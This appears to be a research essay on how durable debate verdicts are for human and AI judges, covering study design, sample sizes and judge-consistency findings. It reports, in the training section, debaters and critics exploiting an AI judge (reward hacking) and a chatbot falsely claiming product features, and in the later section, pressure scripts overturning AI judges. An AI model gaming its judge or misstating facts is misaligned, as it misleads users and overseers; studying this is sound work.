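According to a review of attitude research in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, an attitude can be durable by persisting over time or by resisting attack. Asking judges for their verdict again measures only persistence. Resistance alone isn't a sign of entrenchment, because a reflective judge should also resist a bad argument. A further test should therefore compare how judges respond to strong and weak arguments.

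In the debate about banning cars from a city centre, a strong new argument against the ban might be that ambulances took longer to reach patients in similar cities with a ban. A weak one might be that the mayor of a nearby town dislikes the idea. Experts could rate how much each point would matter if true, because ordinary readers' ratings of how convincing it sounds might reflect style rather than strength. Each judge would get an argument for a randomly chosen side, so the test would also work for judges who haven't voted yet.

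*Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* suggests that this difference depends on what people are trying to do. In its experiment, people read strong arguments for some features of a shower foam and weak arguments for others. Those primed to care about accuracy rated the strongly supported features 2.6 points higher than the weakly supported ones, compared with 1.9 points higher among those primed to care about connectedness. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small.

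Strong and weak arguments should go to different judges. *The paradox of argument strength* reports experiments, on topics such as railway construction and health checks, in which adding clearly weak arguments made a strong one less persuasive. A judge who read both might seem entrenched only because the weak argument had reduced the strong one's effect.

Some judges will move about equally for both kinds of argument. They are neither entrenched nor weighing reasons. Others won't move for the strong argument because they already considered it during the month. The researchers should ask judges about this, since those who thought hard about the question could otherwise look entrenched.

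### Remembering and rereading

Judges in the recall group would write down each side's main arguments, and the flaws they see in them, before voting. Everyone else would do this after voting. The researchers could then score every judge's memory, but the exercise could affect only the recall group's votes. They would check what the judges wrote against the transcript, because people can invent convincing reasons for a choice, as the Swedish participants did for answers they had never given.

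There is good evidence that memory helps persuasion last. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In the last three, a short video taught people to spot emotionally manipulative language. Right after the video, they distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones better than a comparison group, by 0.44 points. After 29 days, the advantage was 0.34 points for people who had watched only that video, 0.64 for those who had also watched a second video after nine days reminding them how to spot such language, and 0.38 for those whose second video only warned them about the threat of misinformation.

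Forgetting can also undo a correction. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* describes earlier research in which people's belief in a corrected myth recovered more after longer delays, and links this to poorer memory of the correction. In *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, people's beliefs distinguished real news from false news better when they remembered the correction. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that a judge who returns to an old opinion may have forgotten the debate rather than reconsidered it.

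One test is to have some judges reread the debate before giving their second verdict. Suppose 70% of judges repeat their original verdict without rereading, and 85% do so after rereading. Rereading would then have prevented half of the changes, probably because many of those judges had forgotten something. Judges who changed sides because they thought of a better argument should mostly keep their new verdict after rereading.

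Rereading also exposes judges to the rhetoric again, so half of the judges who reread should get the same debate with the slant removed. If judges return to their original verdicts only after rereading the slanted version, those verdicts probably depended on the slant.

Judges should read the whole transcript in a fixed order. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that people who had made a choice looked at more information about the option they had chosen, especially if they were confident. This made them more likely to keep the choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. Liu and colleagues already used a suitable method, in which they kept each speech on screen for a minimum time and made judges mark it as read before continuing.

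### Questions with known answers

Some judges would read debates about detective cases, which have known answers, instead of debates on value questions. The researchers could then count how often right and wrong verdicts last, and estimate how much they could infer about a verdict's grounds from the fact that it lasted.

Even this simple comparison needs many verdicts. Of the 448 debate verdicts that Rahman and colleagues analysed, about 314 were right and 134 wrong. If 75% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones had lasted a month, a follow-up would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes that every judge returned and that the verdicts were independent, but most judges gave several.

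The researchers would have to keep the answers secret until after the follow-up. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet or chatbots, but that instruction is easier to follow for a few minutes than for a month. Returning judges should at least say whether they looked anything up.

Even if right verdicts about detective stories last longer, good verdicts about car bans may not. The other tests could show whether judges of value questions respond to strong and weak arguments in much the same way as judges of the mysteries. If they do, it would be more reasonable to apply the detective-story result to value questions too.

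### Answering a related question

In a different test of how deeply a debate affects its judges, Carro and colleagues asked some judges a related question that the debate hadn't covered. A judge who understood the subject better might get it right, while remembering an earlier vote would be no direct help.

The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In the main debate condition, 92 people chose between the two statements, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). With a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but confidence rose 16 points, compared with 10 in the debates.

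The percentages imply that 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right at first switched away from it. That is good evidence that the debates corrected more people than they misled. But the starting accuracy was unusually low, and a final score of 57.6% from 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing.

Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

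The data don't establish that the final accuracy of 58.4% was better than guessing. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, and the test against guessing gave p = 1.0 after a correction for multiple tests. This doesn't prove that there was no effect, because the correction multiplies p-values and caps them at 1. Without the correction, p would be about 0.14, which still isn't statistically significant.

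Carro and colleagues also report that people did about equally well on the related question as on the debated one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a large drop on the related question is possible. The related questions may also have been easier, which we can't rule out because nobody answered them without first reading a debate. A study that included a group who read no debate would need about 620 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gain.

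For value questions, a delayed study could easily add a related question that changes the fact a judge's reason depends on. For example, someone who supports a car ban because of air pollution should support one less strongly in a city where nearly every car is electric. A judge who supports both bans equally strongly may have other good reasons, but should be able to say what they are.

### Why the slanted side has to be random

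Liu and colleagues' statistical model shows why the slant shouldn't always favour the same side. If $P$ is the probability that a judge votes for side A, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta X$$

where $X$ is 1 if side A has the slanted speeches, −1 if side B has them, and 0 if neither does. The term $\alpha$ covers everything else that favours side A, such as better evidence or the judges' existing opinions. The effect of the slant is $\beta$.

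If side A always had the slanted speeches, $X$ would always be 1, and we could estimate only the sum $\alpha + \beta$ from the votes. The rhetoric could then seem to have a lasting effect because the side using it was always right, or because most judges already agreed with that side. If support for side A fell at follow-up, the rhetoric could have worn off, or the news could have changed people's minds about the question. Randomising which side gets the slanted speeches separates these explanations. The same applies if one debater is a stronger AI model than the other.

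The speaking order should be random too. Judges in the detective debates chose the slanted side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, but the order was fixed within each story, so that gap is hard to interpret.

### How many judges it would take

Suppose the main comparison is between judges who read slanted speeches for side A and judges who read them for side B. If 40% of the 17.2-point difference in the detective debates remained after a month, these groups would differ by about 6.9 points. The number of returning judges needed in each group is roughly

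$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{d^2} = \frac{3.92}{0.0688^2} \approx 830$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a vote when the sides are about evenly matched, and $d$ is the difference between the groups.

That makes about 1,660 returning judges, compared with 369 in Liu and colleagues' whole study and 92 in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition. Many more would have to start, because some would drop out. Maertens and colleagues' first two experiments lost 24% and 33% of participants by the ten-day follow-up and 47% to 48% by the one-month follow-up. With 48% attrition, the debate study would need about 1,600 people in each group to start with, or 3,200 in total. With 15% attrition, it would need about 980 in each group.

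This wouldn't be very expensive. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 per session, so 3,200 first sessions would cost about $14,400 before fees and follow-up payments.

A study would need fewer people if each judged several debates. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed an average of 8.8 debates. At that rate, about 190 returning judges could supply 1,660 verdicts. If verdicts from the same person were slightly correlated (0.05), the study would need about 260 judges to get the same statistical precision as from 1,660 independent verdicts. But a judge who has read nine debates may mix them up a month later, which would make verdicts look less durable than they are after a single debate. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate to keep the debates from influencing each other.

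The additional tests vary widely in how many judges they need. These estimates use the same formula, extended to four groups where necessary, and assume one debate per judge:

| Comparison at follow-up | Assumed result | Returning judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted speeches for side A or B | 6.9-point difference | 1,660 |
| Effect of the slant with and without a day-one vote | 6.9 points with a vote, none without | 6,600 |
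| Effect of the slant with and without a day-one vote | 6.9 points with a vote, 3.4 without | 26,500 |
| Strong new argument for side A or B | 20-point difference | 190 |
| Effect of strong and weak new arguments | 20 points for strong, 4 for weak | 1,200 |

The 20-point and 4-point effects are guesses, but if strong arguments do have a large effect, it makes sense to start with new arguments. Testing for commitment by measuring the rhetoric's remaining effect would take thousands more judges, because it compares two small effects.

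### When to ask again, and how often

A longer interval gives judges more time to forget their first vote. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, cite a 1990 study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated a survey answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. They asked 3,809 members of a German panel to recall answers they had given on 11-point scales four months earlier. Memory helped only slightly by then, since people who said they remembered an answer got it right 34% of the time, compared with 27% for people who said they didn't.

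A debate verdict is probably easier to remember because it has only two options. People in the German panel were also more likely to recall extreme answers, at least about their beliefs and attitudes, so judges with strong opinions may remember their votes the longest.

After four months, judges would be less likely to remember their votes, but more of them would drop out and less of the effect would remain to measure. A month seems a reasonable compromise, especially since half of the judges would have no day-one vote to remember. Testing another group at ten days could show whether the effect faded early or gradually.

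The ten-day and one-month groups should contain different people. Maertens and colleagues found that testing people can act as a reminder and make an effect last longer. A judge who votes after ten days might refresh their memory of the debate or become more committed to the verdict. Separate groups avoid this, but they can't show whether individual judges keep switching back and forth. A small extra group could vote every time to help estimate test-retest noise.

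### Using delayed verdicts in training

A month's delay is manageable in an experiment but would be a serious problem in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it had no opposing debater, but the judge remained reliable through many training steps when it had one. An AI judge can score each step immediately. If every round of training had to wait a month for human verdicts, a developer could complete at most twelve rounds a year, and each set of verdicts would apply to debaters that the next round would change.

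Immediate feedback has drawbacks too, because it can reward false claims. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose, but the benefit to customers fell below zero, partly because the chatbot claimed that products had features they lacked. Showing the raters a simulated outcome before they rated largely fixed this without a real wait. This method works when the outcome is clear, such as a television that lacks the promised resolution, but a value question has no agreed outcome to show the judge.

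A developer could train debaters on immediate verdicts and ask a random sample of judges again a month later. If judges changed their minds unusually often about debates won with a certain style of argument, the developer could investigate that style before continuing training. The developer could also use the delayed verdicts to train a model to predict which new verdicts will last, though debaters might learn to exploit that model's mistakes too.

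A training system that uses delayed re-judging would have to do better than one that just asks judges how confident they are. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts were left. Because a confidence rating takes seconds to collect, the delay would be worthwhile only if re-judging caught wrong verdicts that judges had been confident about.

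## What does delay mean when the judge is an AI model?

Waiting has no effect on an AI judge, because a language model's answer depends on its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its context (the text it has been given). If neither changes, asking again after a month is the same as asking again after a second. This matters because AI models do much of the judging in debate training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, the judge was a weaker model whose weights never changed. Carro and colleagues found that debate mostly didn't help weaker AI judges, so it would be useful to have a way to identify an AI judge's unreliable verdicts.

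In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write a model's answer as a probability, $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the rest of the context. A belief shift is a difference between the answer when $c$ is empty and the answer when it is not. They tested models as debaters rather than judges. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9%.

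In this notation, the trouble with delay is easy to see. Deleting the debate from $c$ returns the judge to its original answer, so retention is 0%. Putting the debate back restores the verdict, so retention is 100%. Both figures are true by construction, and neither has anything to do with the quality of the arguments. Researchers therefore have to change something other than the date:

| How the judge is asked again | What this measures |
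|---|---|
| Same debate in a fresh context, with nothing added | Random variation |
| Same debate, with the first verdict shown or hidden | The pull of an earlier answer |
| Same conversation, after unrelated exchanges | Whether other text weakens the debate's influence |
| Same conversation, after someone disputes the verdict | Resistance to pressure |

### Asking again with nothing added

Models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely word. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine leading models to judge, for example, whether a chatbot's answer was safe or whether an AI had written a text. They then repeated each request ten times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The share of verdicts that changed on repetition ranged from 1.1% (Claude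 4.6 Opus) to 11.7% (Grok-4.1 Reasoning).

Other set-ups are noisier. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark. If only two judgments were possible, any two runs would have disagreed about 26% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to the temperature the researchers had chosen. An AI judge's test-retest noise therefore depends partly on its temperature setting, and lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable but does not improve them.

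Averaging many answers has the same limitation. In the debate training experiment, the judge voted eight times on each answer, and the average became the reward. Suppose an answer is wrong and deserves a reward of 0, but the judge accepts it with probability $p$ because it sounds fluent. With $n$ votes, the expected squared error of the reward is

$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If $p$ is 75%, the error is 0.75 with one vote and 0.59 with eight, and no number of votes will bring it below 0.56. Repetition, in the words of *LLM Judges as Raters*, "sharpens a biased estimate". Eight votes didn't stop the model that trained without an opponent from exploiting the judge. In early debate runs, before the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic also exploited the judge. It wrote more and more and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. A person might stop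 being impressed by length after a week, but this judge would have favoured it just as much a year later.

### Hiding the first verdict

Researchers can take a model's first vote and then delete it, whereas to find out how much a first vote commits human judges, they have to stop some of them from voting. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did this with simple factual questions. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and chose again. The advice agreed with its first answer, disagreed or was blank, and the second prompt either showed that answer or masked it.

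Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible first answer, but the reported averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. A judge that would otherwise change about one answer in eight can therefore appear perfectly consistent just because it can see its earlier answer.

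Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier answers. In a separate test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time.

Hiding a model's first verdict removes its commitment to that verdict, but doesn't make the model weigh reasons well. Gemma switched its answer 85% of the time when that answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

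A model asked the same question repeatedly in one conversation can see its earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times. Its probabilities for each option drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. They suggest that the model was responding to its own growing list of answers. If so, agreement between the tenth and eleventh answers shows little about the question, and each repetition should start from a fresh context.

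### Asking again after unrelated exchanges

Filling the conversation with unrelated material looks most like a delay. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for their position on contested issues, such as whether university tenure should stay as it is. They gave each model a short argument for the other side, asked again, put it through eight unrelated question-and-answer exchanges, and asked a third time. A changed position "persisted" if it remained in the third answer and "faded" if the model had gone back to its first answer.

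The table compares arguments based on evidence with a condition that used no persuasion. Each cell gives the shares that persisted, faded and never changed:

| Model | No persuasion | Evidence-based argument |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 52% / 29% / 20% | 68% / 21% / 11% |
| mistral-nemo-12b | 33% / 6% / 62% | 46% / 3% / 51% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 87% / 1% / 13% | 81% / 0% / 19% |

The right-hand column shows that llama-3.1-8b changed position 81% of the time and never went back. But it changed position even more often when nobody had tried to persuade it. Something else must have caused the changes, perhaps a tendency to give a different answer the second time or some feature of the procedure. The effect lasted through all eight exchanges, so without the comparison it would have looked like durable persuasion.

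The control also affects how to interpret the results for gpt-4.1-nano. Right after the argument, 89% of its positions had changed, 9 points more than the 80% that changed without persuasion. For positions that changed and stayed changed, the difference was 17 points. This larger difference probably doesn't mean that the argument's influence doubled while the model answered unrelated questions. Without persuasion, 36% of the changes reversed, compared with 23% after the argument, as one would expect if more of them were just wavering.

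Even with a control, this procedure doesn't measure forgetting, because the argument stays in the context and the model can still draw on every word of it. There is also no way to convert eight questions into a number of days. Deleting the debate and leaving the judge a short summary might imitate a month's wait more closely. If the summary kept a vivid claim but left out the rebuttal, the judge would be in much the same position as the person who remembered the shops' lost trade but forgot the roadworks.

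Persuasion can also affect a model's later work on other topics. Jeong and colleagues had gpt-4.1-nano research an unrelated topic on the web after either a persuasive or a neutral conversation. The research took 56% longer after the persuasive one, whether or not the model had changed its position. But research after a persuasive conversation took only 15% longer than research with no earlier conversation, because the neutral conversation had made the model faster. If an AI judges several debates in the same context, each could therefore affect how it judges the next, and neutral filler between them wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

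### Disputing the verdict

The Meta researchers also challenged their judges' verdicts in up to ten successive messages. In the mildest challenge, they only asked whether the judge was sure. In others, they gave a counterargument, attributed one to an expert, or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another AI read the conversation so far and tailored each message to it.

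The false consensus was the most effective fixed script overall. On tasks with two possible verdicts, it overturned between 25% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. A single AI persuader overturned about half the verdicts on average, compared with 42% for the false consensus. Across all 14 tasks, the AI persuaders overturned between 62% and 91% of verdicts, but that range overstates how persuasive they were because it counts a verdict as overturned if any one of three persuaders succeeded.

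The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety tasks, fixed pushback overturned 12% to 20% of verdicts, depending on the script, compared with 18% to 29% on the difficult items, but the persuaders still overturned 70%.

On tasks with a known right answer, pushback nearly always made the judges less accurate. Between 56% and 63% of their changes under fixed pushback were for the worse, as were 70% of those under the AI persuaders. Changes for the better significantly outnumbered changes for the worse in only 3 of 60 combinations of task and pressure.

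The pushback always opposed the judge's verdict, so a judge that started out mostly right had more right answers to lose. Most changes could therefore be for the worse even if the judges didn't give up right answers more easily than wrong ones. If 80% of a judge's verdicts were right at first and 60% of its changes were for the worse, each wrong verdict was nearly 2.7 times as likely to change as each right one. The judge would be responding to the truth to some extent but still losing accuracy. Rahman and colleagues' human judges showed the same pattern with a single consultant.

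As with people, a verdict that persists may still change when challenged. One task was to decide whether answers to political questions hedged. In its two-verdict version, plain repetition changed 0.1% of verdicts, while the false consensus overturned 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus had the most repeatable verdicts of the nine models but was the fourth easiest to move under sustained pressure.

Agreement between models predicted which verdicts would change under pushback better than one model's agreement with itself over repeated askings. The more of the nine models that agreed on an item at the start, the less often pushback changed the verdict. The average correlation had a magnitude of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for self-agreement. Asking several different models once may therefore be a more useful way for a developer to find fragile verdicts than asking one model many times, though models with similar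 training may also share mistakes.

*Jagged Judges* has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have held out better. The models it tested are also no longer the newest.

### Stability without reflection

In one respect, a repeated verdict is easier to interpret when it comes from an AI judge than from a human one. An AI judge in a fresh context doesn't remember its first vote and hasn't defended it to friends or spent a month reading one side of the issue, so commitment to that vote can't explain why it gives the same verdict again.

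But by the time a person repeats a verdict, they have forgotten parts of the debate, been in different moods, and perhaps thought of an objection. None of this happens to a model between runs, so its repeated verdict may only reflect a bias built into the weights. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) scored judges' agreement between repeated runs on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.978, so re-asking alone couldn't have distinguished them. Yet swapping the order of the two answers being judged changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and only 2.0% of Gemini's.

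A more consistent judge can even be less accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings in 97.3% of repeated evaluations and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but Qwen's ratings were closer to those of people. This comparison covers only two small models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A good judge should also change its verdict when the case changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by making two kinds of small edits to the material being judged. The first kind left the relevant quality unchanged, and the second altered it. Judges that reliably ignored the first kind scored 0.945 for holding steady but only 0.319 for responding to the second. In the terms used for human judges, they resisted weak arguments but also mostly missed strong ones. This looks more like entrenchment than reflection,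 even though they had no earlier vote to protect.

Fresh contexts also allow a test that can't be done with people. Someone who has read a slanted debate can't unread it, so researchers have to compare different groups or wait for the slant to wear off. An AI judge can read the slanted version in one context and the plain version in another, without either reading affecting the other. If its verdicts differ by more than its ordinary noise, the rhetoric caused the difference. Liu and colleagues did something similar, using six AI judges to select their rewritten detective debates. The test doesn't need an answer key, so it would work for value questions such as the car ban. It would miss any bias that affects both versions equally, such as a preference for one side that the model picked up in training.
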